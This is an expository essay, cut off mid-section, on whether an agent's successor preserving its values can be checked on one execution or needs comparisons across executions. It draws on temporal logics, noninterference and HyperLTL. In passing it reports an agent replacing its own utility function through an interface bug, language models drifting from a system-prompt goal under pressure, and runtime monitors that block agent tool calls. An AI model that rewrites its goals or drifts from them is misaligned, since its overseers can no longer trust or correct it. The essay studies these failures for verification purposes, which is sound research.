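# Value preservation as a hyperproperty: why comparing an agent with its successor can take more than one execution

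## Executions, specifications and agents that replace themselves

Value preservation is a requirement on agents that can modify or replace themselves. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents could also rewrite their own program or build another program to take over from them. The modified or newly built agent that acts in the original's place is its successor, and what the designers established about the original may not hold for the successor. The successor preserves the original's values if it does as well as the original would have done, judged by the original's goals.

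The words "would have" make this an odd thing to specify, because they refer to two courses of events, one with the successor in charge and one with the original still in charge, and at most one of them happens. Computer scientists mostly write requirements that a single execution, or one run of the program, can meet or break. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement on the whole set of a program's executions a "hyperproperty". Whether value preservation has to be a hyperproperty depends a good deal on what one takes the claim to mean.

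### Three claims about a successor

People who call a successor safe may mean any of these:

- The successor stores the same goal as the original.
- It acts as the original would have: given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs. This is behaviour preservation.
- It does as well by the original's lights, perhaps by acting quite differently. This is value preservation.

They are easy to confuse because a well-known argument connects them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all systems that approximate rational economic behaviour will protect their utility functions from modification, because a goal is more likely to be reached if future versions of the agent also work towards it. (A utility function represents a goal by assigning a numerical score to each course of events.) The agent therefore preserves its goal as a means to getting results. This can fail,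 for instance if a rewrite leaves the goal unchanged but damages the planning code.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where an agent's success depends on whether it is judged by its old goal or its new one. Designers set a generally intelligent agent to play chess through a text interface, with a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. The interface has a bug, and the agent finds that it can submit a string that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. After the change, it does perfectly by its new goal whatever happens on the board, though it may do terribly by the old one. The phrase "the agent still achieves its goals" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which version's goals we mean. In value preservation, we always mean the original agent's goals.

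### A request-and-answer agent

The literature on these subjects seems to have no standard example of an agent and its successor that is short enough to write out in full, so this one is made up. In every round, the agent receives a request, x or y, and answers A or B. The requests can come in any order. A flag, fixed throughout each run, marks whether the original or the successor is acting. The original and Successor 1 both answer x with A and y with B. Successor 2 always answers A.

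| Requests | Original | Successor 1 | Successor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, x, x, x | A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A |
| x, y, x, y | A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B | A, A, A, A |

On a run with only x requests, successor 2 gives the same answers as the original, so nobody watching could tell them apart.

Successor 2 does not preserve the original's behaviour, since a single y request is enough to show the difference. Whether it preserves value depends on the original's goal. If the goal is to give every request its matching answer, successor 2 does worse as soon as a y comes in. If the goal gives credit only for x requests, the original gains nothing by answering y with B, and successor 2 does exactly as well on every possible run. Whether successor 2 preserves the stored goal is a separate question, because it might hold an intact copy of the original's goal next to a broken lookup table,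 and the requests and answers alone would not reveal this.

### Traces, systems and two kinds of requirement

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states, s₀s₁s₂…, in which each state after the first results from a single atomic action in the previous state. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever, so the sequence is still infinite. Such a sequence is called a **trace**.

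Whoever builds the model chooses what a state contains. For the request-and-answer agent, a state consists of the flag, the request and the answer, and successor 2's run on x requests repeats the triple (successor, x, A). These states don't contain a goal, so one can't write down the claim that the successor stores the same goal without adding the goal to the state. Clarkson and Schneider leave the set of states open for a related reason. With rich enough states, a trace can encode most other ways of representing an execution.

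A **system** is a non-empty set T containing every trace that the agent and its environment can produce together. The example gives two systems, T₁ and T₂, which both contain every run of the original. T₁ also contains every run of successor 1, and T₂ also contains every run of successor 2. Each system has two traces for every infinite sequence of requests, one for each setting of the flag.

A **trace property** is a set P of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system satisfies it when all its traces are in the set:

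T ⊆ P

One can check a trace property one trace at a time, and a system fails it if even a single trace does. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of guaranteed service, which requires that every request for service eventually gets a response.

A **hyperproperty** is a set H of sets of traces, that is, a set of acceptable systems. A system satisfies it when the system as a whole is a member:

T ∈ H

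Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics*, still use the same two conditions.

An example about response times from Clarkson and Schneider shows why the difference between ⊆ and ∈ matters. One policy requires the mean response time in each execution to be under one second, and another requires the mean over all executions to be under one second. Suppose a system has ten executions with one request each, and the response takes half a second in nine of them and three seconds in the tenth. The slow execution violates the first policy, but the system satisfies the second because the overall mean is 0.75 seconds. If the nine fast executions are removed, the remaining system has a mean of three seconds and violates the second policy, although its only trace belonged to a system that satisfied it. The second policy therefore can't be a trace property,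 because if all the traces of T are in a trace property P, then so are all the traces of any part of T.

A second example, discussed by Chalupa and colleagues, is the requirement that a system produce an output for any possible input. No single trace can violate it, because a violation consists of missing traces. T₁ and T₂ both meet this requirement. It should hold when we compare agents, because if y requests never arrived in T₂, there would be no run in which successor 2 answered differently from the original.

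Every trace property P has a counterpart among the hyperproperties, which Clarkson and Schneider call the *lift* of P. The lift is the set of all subsets of P, so the same systems satisfy both. Clarkson and Schneider also point out that any requirement on a set of traces is a hyperproperty by definition, so "value preservation is a hyperproperty" is, taken literally, a very weak claim. The dispute is over whether value preservation is more than the lift of some trace property. There is a short proof that it is, if value preservation means that the successor acts as the original would have and this is read as a comparison inside one system. But several views on the subject involve rejecting that reading or finding a way around it.

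### Formulas for one trace and for branching futures

Infinite sets of infinite sequences are awkward to write out. Temporal logics provide short formulas for many of the useful ones. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for programs in 1977, a formula is true or false of one trace. Here are its three best-known operators, applied to the example:

- G(x → A), "always": in every round, if the request is x, the answer is A. T₁ and T₂ both satisfy this.
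- F B, "eventually": in some round the answer is B. A run with only x requests breaks it, so neither system satisfies it.
- A U y, "until": a y request comes at some point, and in every round before that the answer is A.

"Eventually" and "always" can be defined using "until", because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". LTL has one other basic operator, X, which means "in the next state". A system satisfies an LTL formula when every one of its traces does, so each formula defines a trace property. Chalupa and colleagues conclude from this that LTL cannot express a property that involves comparing several executions.

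Alpern and Schneider sort trace properties by how they can fail. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing", so every violation occurs at an identifiable point in the trace and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property requires some "good thing", so every finite beginning of a trace has a continuation that satisfies it. The property A U y combines safety and liveness.

Computation tree logic (CTL) instead describes a tree of possible futures. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) takes a finite graph of states and transitions and unfolds it from a starting state into an infinite tree, in which each path is one future. CTL formulas put a quantifier over paths, A for "all" or E for "some", in front of each temporal operator. AF f means that f eventually holds on every path, AG f means that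 f holds at every state on every path, and EF f means that at least one path leads to a state where f holds.

Their own example has two processes that share a resource. With words in place of their symbols, the formula AG(try → AF enter) means that whenever the first process starts trying to get in, it will get in sooner or later, whatever path the system takes. For "some future", consider AG EF B in the request-and-answer example: from every state the agent can reach, some future contains the answer B. T₁ satisfies this, since a y request can always come. T₂ does not, because once the flag is set to successor 2 no future contains a B. (The operators' letter A, for "all", has nothing to do with the answer A.)

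CTL formulas can distinguish some systems that LTL formulas cannot. Farzan's (2020) course slides, *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, reproduce a textbook example with two vending machines. After payment, the first machine chooses between soda and beer, while the second has a button for each drink and blocks one of them. If an observer sees only payments and drinks, both machines have the same traces and so satisfy the same LTL formulas. But a CTL formula can express that there is a state after payment from which either drink can come next, which is true only of the first machine. Neither logic contains the other, but CTL* contains both.

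The vending machine example also shows a limit of trace sets. Systems with the same traces satisfy the same hyperproperties, so hyperproperties, like LTL formulas, cannot distinguish systems that differ only in when a choice is made. The remedy is again to put more into the state, in this case which button the machine has blocked. A formula can also refer to many futures without comparing them. AG EF B requires every state to have a future containing B, but it does not compare the answers in two runs round by round.

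### Agents that choose their next version

The remaining piece is a model in which the agent replaces itself. Everitt and colleagues begin with the usual cycle, in which the agent takes an action aₜ at each step t and the environment returns a percept eₜ. The agent's *policy* π is a rule that maps the whole history so far to the next action.

They then split the action into two parts, aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁). The first, ǎₜ, acts on the world, and the second, pₜ₊₁, is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. That policy in turn picks a world action and another name. Names are necessary because a policy is a function whose outputs are actions. If actions contained whole policies, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. A natural choice of name is the text of a program, which an interpreter turns into a policy. Some policies will then have no name. A policy that always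 names itself is *non-modifying*.

In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function uₜ₊₁, and the next policy is whichever one is optimal for that function. This variant is closer to the original than it looks because, as Everitt and colleagues observe, any policy is optimal for some utility function, at least in the ordinary setting without self-modification. One such function assigns maximum utility exactly when the latest action agrees with the policy. This makes it hard to infer an agent's stored goal from its behavior, since any record of behavior fits at least one goal constructed to match it.

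A run of such an agent is a sequence ǎ₁π₂e₁ǎ₂π₃e₂…, so it is already a trace, with the chosen policy as part of the state. The request-and-answer agent is a simplified case with two policies, where the choice between them comes before the first round and is final. A fuller version would let the successor take over partway through a run, at a "swap point".

To judge the agent, Everitt and colleagues use the first utility function, u₁, throughout. Performance is the expected value of

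u₁(step 1) + γ·u₁(step 2) + γ²·u₁(step 3) + …

where u₁ gives each step a score between 0 and 1 in the light of the history up to then, the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later scores count for less, and at every step the agent acts on the policy then in force. This is "by the original's lights" in symbols. It is also an average over possible histories, which makes it more like the mean response time over all executions than like guaranteed service. With this yardstick they prove, among other things, that a perfectly rational agent which foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function will make only harmless ones.

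In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) apply the model to agents that reason imperfectly and add the comparison that the yardstick lacks. They let the agent run and modify itself for t steps, then estimate how much future value it loses relative to the original, unmodified agent in the same environment state. This last condition matters because it puts the original in the situation its successor has brought about, rather than the one the original would have brought about had it been in charge from the start.

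Both papers assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, which no real agent can, and that a modification has no direct effect on the world. They also assume a clear boundary between agent and environment. Tětek and colleagues concede that when an agent is physically part of its environment, what counts as a self-modification is unclear and may be impossible to define. Even within the model, the boundary can be surprising. An agent that learns by a standard method such as Q-learning constantly changes its responses, but under the definition of Everitt and colleagues it never modifies itself, because one fixed rule from histories to actions covers everything it learns. A Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock does modify itself.

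A rewrite can also change parts of an agent other than its policy and goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: the hypotheses it can represent, the algorithm that updates them, the layer that decides which edits to accept, its memory, and its reward or utility interface. A successor could keep the utility interface and current policy intact yet lose the ability to learn from correction. A trace that records only requests, answers and a stored goal would not show this loss until the two agents' answers began to differ.

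## The view that a single execution is enough

The obvious way to specify value preservation is to add the goal to the state and require that it never change in any single execution. A more ambitious way is to include the original agent's whole policy in the specification and check the successor's answers against it. Together, these specifications make a good case that value preservation is an ordinary trace property. Computer scientists developed the theory for programs in general, so the formulas for successor agents are applications of that theory, not published results.

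### Keeping the stored goal

Add a variable to each state, called goal, that holds the agent's current goal. For any particular goal g, the LTL formula

goal = g → G(goal = g)

means that an agent which starts with g keeps g forever. If there are finitely many possible goals, joining one such formula for each gives "always, the stored goal equals the first goal". This is a safety property, since the "bad thing" is the first step at which the variable changes. It is also easy to prove. A verifier only has to check that no single transition alters the variable, and then it can't change on any trace. Requirements of this kind are called invariants.

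The invariant rules out some real failures. For example, the chess agent of Everitt and colleagues, which replaces its utility function with the constant 1, violates the invariant as soon as the change takes effect.

But the invariant doesn't guarantee that anything acts on the goal. Successor 2 satisfies the invariant if its stored goal is intact, however it answers y. In the version of Everitt and colleagues' model where agents modify only their policies, the utility function stays equal to u₁ by definition, so the invariant holds on every run. They prove that an agent in this model is indifferent between rewrites if its planning ignores how a rewrite will affect its later actions. It may then adopt a policy that does arbitrarily badly by u₁, for example by damaging its own circuitry.

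Something similar happens with language models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a stock-trading simulation in which the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) set the goal of maximizing profit. GPT-4o-mini traded for 30 steps while receiving messages that pressed it to abandon that goal, and it drifted away from it. Another model then took over for ten steps. The text of the goal never changed, and the "thinking" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually seemed to identify it correctly, but they struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini stuck to it. The rates may not carry over to other cases, because these models date from 2025 and every takeover continued the same recorded run. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that a model's goal can be intact while its behaviour fails to follow it.

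The invariant is also too strict in some ways. A successor that doubles every utility would make the same choices, but it violates the invariant because the stored function is different. So does a successor whose designers have corrected its goal on purpose. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, asks evaluators to distinguish authorized changes in human goals from unauthorized drift. If the state records authorizations, LTL can handle this:

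G(goal = g → (X(goal = g) ∨ authorized))

This is still a requirement on single traces, and it still leaves open whether the agent acts on the goal.

### Writing the original into the specification

Suppose instead that the designers know exactly what the original does, and that its policy is fixed. In the request-and-answer example the policy fits on one line:

G((x → A) ∧ (y → B))

The formula requires that request x get answer A and request y get answer B in every round. On the requests x, x, y, successor 2 follows the formula for two rounds and violates it in the third, and no later answer can undo the violation. Finding the violation doesn't require running the original, because the formula already specifies everything the original would have done.

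The same move works for much larger policies. Let f be any deterministic policy that maps the requests so far to the next answer, and let P_f be the set of traces in which the answer in each round n is f(r₁, …, rₙ), where r₁, …, rₙ are the requests up to then. For any given sequence of requests, the original has only one possible run. So comparing a successor's run with the original's run on the same requests gives the same verdict as checking whether the successor's run is in P_f. The requirement becomes

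T ⊆ P_f

which is the definition of satisfying a trace property. The policy f need not be short, and the original's program text would do. It does have to be out of the successor's reach, since an agent that can edit the standard can always pass. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* makes a similar demand, that people be able to test behavioural standards independently of the rule under revision.

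This may look like a way of specifying behaviour preservation only, but the main theorem of Everitt and colleagues has the same form and is about value. Let Q₁(h, a) be the future score, by u₁, that the agent expects from taking action a after history h. If the first policy π₁ is optimal and takes account of the effects of self-modification, then after every history h that the agent actually reaches,

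Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where πₜ is the policy then in force. The later policy may choose a different action as long as that action is expected to do equally well. Given π₁ and Q₁, one can check the equation along a single history, so it defines a trace property even though it contains an expected value. Everitt and colleagues note that a later policy may act badly after histories the agent should never reach. A trace property has the same scope, because it only constrains traces that the system contains.

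Researchers have measured goal drift both with and without a second run. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues, who built the original trading simulation, subtract the result of the run under test from that of a baseline run without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the run under test, its drift through actions is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Menon and colleagues compute drift from the portfolio in a single run, with 0 for wholly aligned and 1 for wholly misaligned. They can do this because the simulation sorts the stocks in advance. However, this measure compares the agent with a perfectly aligned one, and the original agent may not have been perfectly aligned. An agent that always put 80% into aligned stocks and 20% into misaligned ones would score 0.2 even if it had not changed.

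One recorded run of the original can't always stand in for its policy. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) deals with software that checks requirements relating several executions. In one of its examples, the checker can store the first trace and compare every later trace with it, instead of comparing every pair. This would be unsafe for the request-and-answer agent. If the stored run contained only x requests, we would learn nothing from it about y, whereas f covers every sequence of requests.

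### Policies that count

Although P_f is always a trace property, LTL may not be able to express it. Suppose the original answers B in every even-numbered round, whatever the request, and answers normally in odd-numbered rounds. After a long series of y requests, all answered with B, an x comes in. The right answer is A if the number of rounds so far is even and B if it is odd.

No LTL formula can track this. Liu (2016), in *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages*, credits Wolper with first pointing out, in 1983, that no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even moment". *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out the general limit, which is that LTL expresses only "counter-free" sets of traces. In such a set, once a block of states has repeated enough times in a row, further repetitions don't affect whether the trace is acceptable. In the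 example, however, each additional y round changes which answer to x is right.

A Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences, can check the requirement using one state for odd rounds and another for even rounds. It reads one trace at a time, so the requirement remains a trace property. Alternatively, the designers can add an odd/even marker to the agent's state, which lets LTL express the requirement.

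### Originals with free choices

Some originals have several possible runs on the same requests. Say the original may answer y with either A or B. There is no function f to compare with, but the designers can still collect all the original's possible runs in a set O and require every successor run to be one of them. With S for the set of successor runs, the requirement is

S ⊆ O

This is set inclusion again, with O as the trace property.

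Programmers call this relation refinement. *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) describes the idea behind it, that programs are themselves a kind of specification. In the paper's example, a specification requires a variable to grow by at least two. A program that adds either three or five refines this specification, and a program that always adds three refines the first program.

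The successor's states will usually differ from the original's, if only because the flag has a different value. Clarkson and Schneider allow for this by applying a function to each trace separately, for instance to delete the flag, before checking the inclusion. When the internal workings also differ, engineers can use a refinement mapping, which Abadi and Lamport define in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988) as a map from the states of a lower-level specification to those of a higher-level one. It maps steps to steps and behaviours to behaviours, so engineers can work out the original's matching run from the successor's.

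Inclusion is sometimes too permissive. If the original may answer y either way, successor 2 passes, because the original could have always answered A. That seems right if the original was indifferent. But perhaps the original answered B whenever a request was urgent, and the model leaves out urgency. The choice then looks free when it isn't, and inclusion will accept a successor that ignores urgency.

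### Outcomes in a known environment

A fixed reference can also cover results. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) uses shortest paths as an example of a hyperproperty, because one run shows whether an agent reached the required state but not whether another run would have got there sooner. But if the designers know the map and have calculated that the original needs 12 steps, they can require the successor to arrive within 12 steps and check this with a single run.

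When the right number depends on events, the designers can calculate it from the recorded run. Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop each morning, and its goal is to serve every customer. The shop starts with 5 items. The original would order 3 a day and the successor orders 2. Demand over three days is 4, 1 and 7.

| Day | Demand | Left over, successor | Left over, original (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
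| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0, one customer unserved | 2 |

The successor did worse on this run. The right-hand column required no second execution, because it can be calculated from the original's policy, the arithmetic of the shop and the recorded demand. In general, let t be the successor's run and t* the run calculated from t by putting the original in charge from the start. "The successor does at least as well" is a trace property because it corresponds to a set of traces, namely every t that scores at least as well as its t* by the original's goal.

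This works only if the agent's choices don't affect demand. If the unserved customer never comes back, the demand recorded on day 4 isn't what the original agent would have faced.

### Where the argument stops

The argument works when the specification contains the original's policy, or the full set of its possible runs, and the requirement can be judged separately for each run. For outcomes, the designers must also know how the environment responds and have a record of its outside inputs. There are four ways for this to fail:

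- **The specification doesn't contain the original.** Someone may want a single requirement that works for any original: whatever it does, the successor does the same. If the original always answered A, successor 2 would preserve its behaviour perfectly, yet G((x → A) ∧ (y → B)) would reject it. Each original needs its own formula. The general requirement has to find the original's behaviour in the system's other runs, and HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that can refer to several traces at once, can express that.
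- **Nobody knows how the environment would have responded to the action not taken.** Even if the rewrite itself has no direct effect on the world, as Everitt and colleagues assume, what the agent perceives may still depend on its actions. A recorded percept is then a safe guide only until the two policies first choose differently.
- **The claim is that an option remains available.** Clarkson and Schneider give the example that some run from each starting state terminates, though not all runs must. No linear-time formula expresses this, and the nearest substitute requires every run to terminate. "The operators could still shut the successor down" has the same form. Designers can instead require the successor to stop whenever someone presses the button, but a run in which nobody presses it meets that requirement trivially.
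- **The claim is about an average over runs.** As with response times, only an average within a single run is a trace property, and LTL may not be able to express even that. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window.

### Practical advantages

Where the conditions hold, there are good reasons to prefer a trace property. If it is also a safety property, a violation shows up after finitely many steps of one run, so a monitor can watch for it while the agent is working. Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. Basin et al. (2012) summarize his result as showing that only safety properties of traces qualify.

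Monitors of this kind already exist for AI agents. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls against rules such as "validate an intermediate result before another tool uses it". In one driving-related run, the agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate, without validating it, to mark moving objects. Each call looked harmless on its own, but the sequence broke the rule, and the monitor can identify and block the offending call. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It checks only tool calls, so it misses computations hidden inside a script. Li and colleagues did not design it for successors, but "x gets A and y gets B" is a simpler rule than many of theirs.

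Trace properties also survive the removal of behaviours. If engineers have proved that a successor stays within P while choosing freely between two methods, they can later restrict it to one method without a new proof. Hyperproperties in general lack this guarantee, and removing behaviours can violate some of them. A version that adds behaviours needs a new check for both kinds of property.

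## The view that two executions must be compared

A formula that contains the original agent's policy works only for that agent. Suppose a company wants to show that its retraining procedure never changes any agent's behaviour. The requirement then has to compare the successor's runs with whatever runs the original has in the same system. On this view, behaviour preservation is a hyperproperty that isn't the lift of any trace property. This has a short proof, and the logic HyperLTL can express the comparison. Both the proof and the logic come from computer security research on defining secrecy, so the formulas for successor agents again apply published theory.

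### From secrecy to hyperproperties

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed **noninterference** as a simple way to state that information doesn't flow from some users of a computer to others. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

In their model, a machine starts in a fixed state, and each command moves it to another state. Let w be a sequence of commands, let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w, and let C be a set of commands we are worried about. Write purge(w) for the sequence that remains when we delete every command in C from w. The commands in C don't interfere with u if, for every w,

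out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

For example, C might contain the commands that create, change or delete a file. If the file didn't exist at the start, noninterference means that the machine always reports to u that the file doesn't exist, whatever other users have done with those commands.

This definition fits successor agents well. Let C contain a single command, "replace", which puts the successor in charge. Deleting it from w gives the sequence in which the same requests arrive but the original stays in charge. If "replace" doesn't interfere with the users, the successor gives them the answers that the original would have given. For example, if w is x, replace, y, then purge(w) is x, y. The original answers the y with B and successor 2 answers it with A, so replacing the original with successor 2 interferes. With successor 1, the users could never tell from the answers that the original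 had been replaced.

The equation refers to two runs, one on w and one on purge(w). McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that requirements like this aren't trace properties. One of his examples is the requirement that anything ordinary users can see be compatible with anything privileged users might do. A system that contains every possible trace satisfies it. A smaller system, with only the traces in which each privileged input reappears one step later as output to the ordinary users, leaks every privileged input and violates the requirement. Removing traces from a system that satisfies a trace property can't make it violate that property, so this requirement isn't a trace property. McLean concluded that such requirements are sets of trace sets. He credited Jim Gray with first pointing out, by a different argument, that they aren't trace properties.

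McLean also considered whether a trace property could be a good enough approximation. Abadi and Lamport had noticed that the average response time over one long execution approximates the average over all executions, but McLean doubted that secrecy could be approximated as conveniently. For behaviour preservation, designers who know the original's policy can use it as a fixed reference for checking the successor. Without that knowledge, it's hard to see what they could learn about the original from a single run of the successor.

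Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word "hyperproperty" in a 2008 conference paper, which they later expanded. They credit McLean with first treating security policies as properties of trace sets. All the information-flow policies they examined were hyperproperties but not trace properties. They call this only suggestive, because researchers don't agree on what counts as an information-flow policy.

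### Why no trace property will do

McLean's proof works by removing traces, but this method doesn't work for behaviour preservation. If every successor run agrees with every original run on the same requests, they still agree after we delete some of the runs. We have to add traces instead.

If two systems satisfy a trace property P, so does their union, the system that contains all the traces of both:

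if T ⊆ P and T′ ⊆ P, then T ∪ T′ ⊆ P

In two simple systems, T_A and T_B, every request is x. The original and the successor both always answer A in T_A, and both always answer B in T_B.

| System | Original's possible answers | Successor's possible answers | Behaviour preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_A | A, A, A, … | A, A, A, … | yes |
| T_B | B, B, B, … | B, B, B, … | yes |
| T_A ∪ T_B | A, A, A, … or B, B, B, … | A, A, A, … or B, B, B, … | no |

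The union has four traces. In one the original answers A throughout, and in another the successor answers the same requests with B throughout, so the union doesn't preserve behaviour. Suppose some trace property P expressed behaviour preservation. T_A and T_B both preserve behaviour, so all four traces would be in P, and the union would satisfy P without preserving behaviour. Therefore no trace property expresses behaviour preservation.

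This is consistent with the fixed-reference argument. If the designers settle in advance that the original answers A, then T_B is unacceptable and the proof doesn't apply.

The union could easily come about in practice, even if nobody would set out to build an agent that answers every request in two ways. Suppose an agent reads a setting when it starts, and the setting determines whether it answers A or B. If a replacement sometimes loses the setting, the successor may answer B where the original would have answered A. If the states don't include the setting, the traces of this system are exactly the four in the union.

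Whether behaviour preservation is a trace property depends on what the model builder puts into the states. Suppose the state includes the setting, and only runs with the same setting are compared. This helps with the particular example, but the proof that behaviour preservation isn't a trace property still works for two systems that have the same setting and different answers. The proof fails only if the state determines what the original would answer, for instance by including the original's program text, because each trace then contains its own standard of comparison.

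A more general fact explains why McLean's proof and the union proof use opposite operations. A requirement that at least one system meets is the lift of a trace property exactly when it still holds after removing traces from an acceptable system and after pooling any number of acceptable systems. Every lift meets both conditions. For the converse, let P be the set of all traces in acceptable systems. P is acceptable because the requirement holds after pooling, and every subset of P is acceptable because the requirement holds after removal. No acceptable system has a trace outside P, so the acceptable systems are exactly the subsets of P, and the requirement is the lift of P. McLean's secrecy requirement can fail after removal, whereas behaviour preservation still holds after removal but can fail after pooling.

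*Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) gives an intuitive reason why standard automata can't recognise most hyperproperties. An automaton that reads one trace at a time would have to carry an infinite amount of information from each trace to the next. To check a successor this way, the automaton would have to remember the original agent's answers to every sequence of requests.

### What branching-time logics can compare

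CTL and CTL* already have quantifiers over paths, so one might hope to compare two paths by writing AA φ, "for all paths, for all paths, φ". Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, show why this fails. In CTL*, some formulas are true or false of a path and others of a state. A state formula is true of a path if it is true at the path's first state. To evaluate AA φ at a state s, we therefore go through these steps:

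1. AA φ is true at s if A φ is true of every path p that starts at s.
2. A φ is a state formula, so it is true of p if it is true at the first state of p, which is s again.
3. A φ is true at s if φ is true of every path p′ that starts at s.

By step 3, φ can refer only to p′ and no longer to p, so AA φ means the same as A φ. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, describe this as having only one path "in scope" at any place in a formula. Similarly, in "for every number n, for every number n, n is greater than 3", the second "for every number n" overrides the first.

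The scope argument explains why the obvious formula doesn't work, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer one. If we care only about the first n rounds, a cleverer one exists. With two possible requests, there are 2 request histories of one round, 4 of two rounds, and so on up to 2ⁿ histories of n rounds. This makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 histories altogether, or 14 for n = 3. For each of them, we can write down that the two versions must not disagree about the last request. Take the history x, y, and start in a state just before round 1. In CTL, EX f means that f holds in some next state. With orig and succ for the two settings of the flag, half of what we need is

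¬( EX(orig ∧ x ∧ EX(y ∧ B)) ∧ EX(succ ∧ x ∧ EX(y ∧ A)) )

This formula rules out the case where some run of the original answers the y with B and some run of the successor answers it with A. T₂ fails because it violates this formula. The other half is the same formula with A and B swapped. For three rounds we join 28 such formulas, and the result is true exactly when the successor preserves the original's behaviour for three rounds. No part of the long formula has two paths in scope. The comparison works because we wrote out the same requests on both sides.

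The list soon becomes impractical, with 2,046 histories for ten rounds and more than two million for twenty. It can still be enough in principle if we know how large the agents are. If the original's part of the model has m states and the successor's has k, any disagreement after the same requests first appears within m × k rounds, because the shortest route to it never repeats a pair of states. So even CTL can express behaviour preservation for all systems up to a given size. The remaining question is whether one formula can do it for runs of any length and agents of any size.

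*Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, by Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, answers a question of this kind for secrecy by proving that no formula of the μ-calculus, a logic that includes CTL*, expresses secrecy in general. The paper defines a property as secret if every run of interest has a counterpart that looks the same to the observer, and exactly one of the two has the property. The proof uses trees in which the observer sees only how many steps the system has taken. In the special case it considers, the property is secret if every level below the root contains both a node that has it and a node that lacks it. No finite automaton that reads trees can check this for all trees, and every μ-calculus formula corresponds to such an automaton.

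Koleini and colleagues describe this as a result about "opacity", a family of policies that prevent observers from learning whether something is true. The theorem leaves open whether the μ-calculus can express other comparisons. Alur and colleagues add that a similar proof covers a general form of noninterference, even after one combines the program with a copy of itself, but they don't write out that proof.

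We can use the same link between formulas and automata for behaviour preservation. Suppose every request is x and both versions are deterministic. The system is then a tree with two branches, one for the original's answers and one for the successor's. The successor preserves behaviour if the two sequences of answers are identical. An automaton reads the tree from the root down. At the fork, it sends one of its finitely many internal states along each branch, then reads the branches independently.

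Suppose the automaton accepts every tree whose branches are identical. There are infinitely many sequences of answers but only finitely many pairs of internal states, so it must be able to use the same pair for two different sequences, v and w. It then also accepts the tree with v on one branch and w on the other, which it should reject. So no formula of CTL, CTL* or the μ-calculus expresses behaviour preservation for runs of unlimited length. If runs stop mattering after n rounds, there are only finitely many sequences to distinguish, and the argument no longer applies.

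### HyperLTL

HyperLTL solves the scope problem by giving each trace a name. As Clarkson and colleagues define it, a formula begins with quantifiers, ∀π ("for every trace π") or ∃π ("for some trace π"). After them comes an LTL formula in which every basic statement carries the name of a trace. For example, y_π means that the request on trace π is y. The full grammar is

ψ ::= ∃π. ψ | ∀π. ψ | φ

φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

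where a is any basic statement about a state. We can define "and", "implies", F and G from these in the usual way.

To evaluate a formula on a system T, we keep a list of which trace each name stands for. The list starts out empty.

- ∀π. ψ is true if ψ is true whichever trace of T we enter for π.
- ∃π. ψ is true if ψ is true for at least one trace of T that we could enter for π.
- a_π is true if a holds in the first state of the trace entered for π.
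- X φ is true if φ is true after we drop the first state of every trace on the list.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true if φ₂ becomes true after we drop some number of states, possibly none, from every trace on the list, and φ₁ is true after we drop any smaller number.

In ∀π. ∀π′. φ, assigning a trace to π′ does not change the trace assigned to π, so φ can refer to both. The temporal operators move all the traces forward together, so the formula compares round 5 of one run with round 5 of the other. LTL is the special case with a single ∀π at the front.

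### A formula for behaviour preservation

To build the formula for the request-and-answer agent, we compare any two runs, ∀π. ∀π′, where the first belongs to the original and the second to the successor, orig_π ∧ succ_π′. The flag never changes during a run, so it's enough to check it in the first state. In a given round, the answers agree if A_π ↔ A_π′, and the requests agree if x_π ↔ x_π′.

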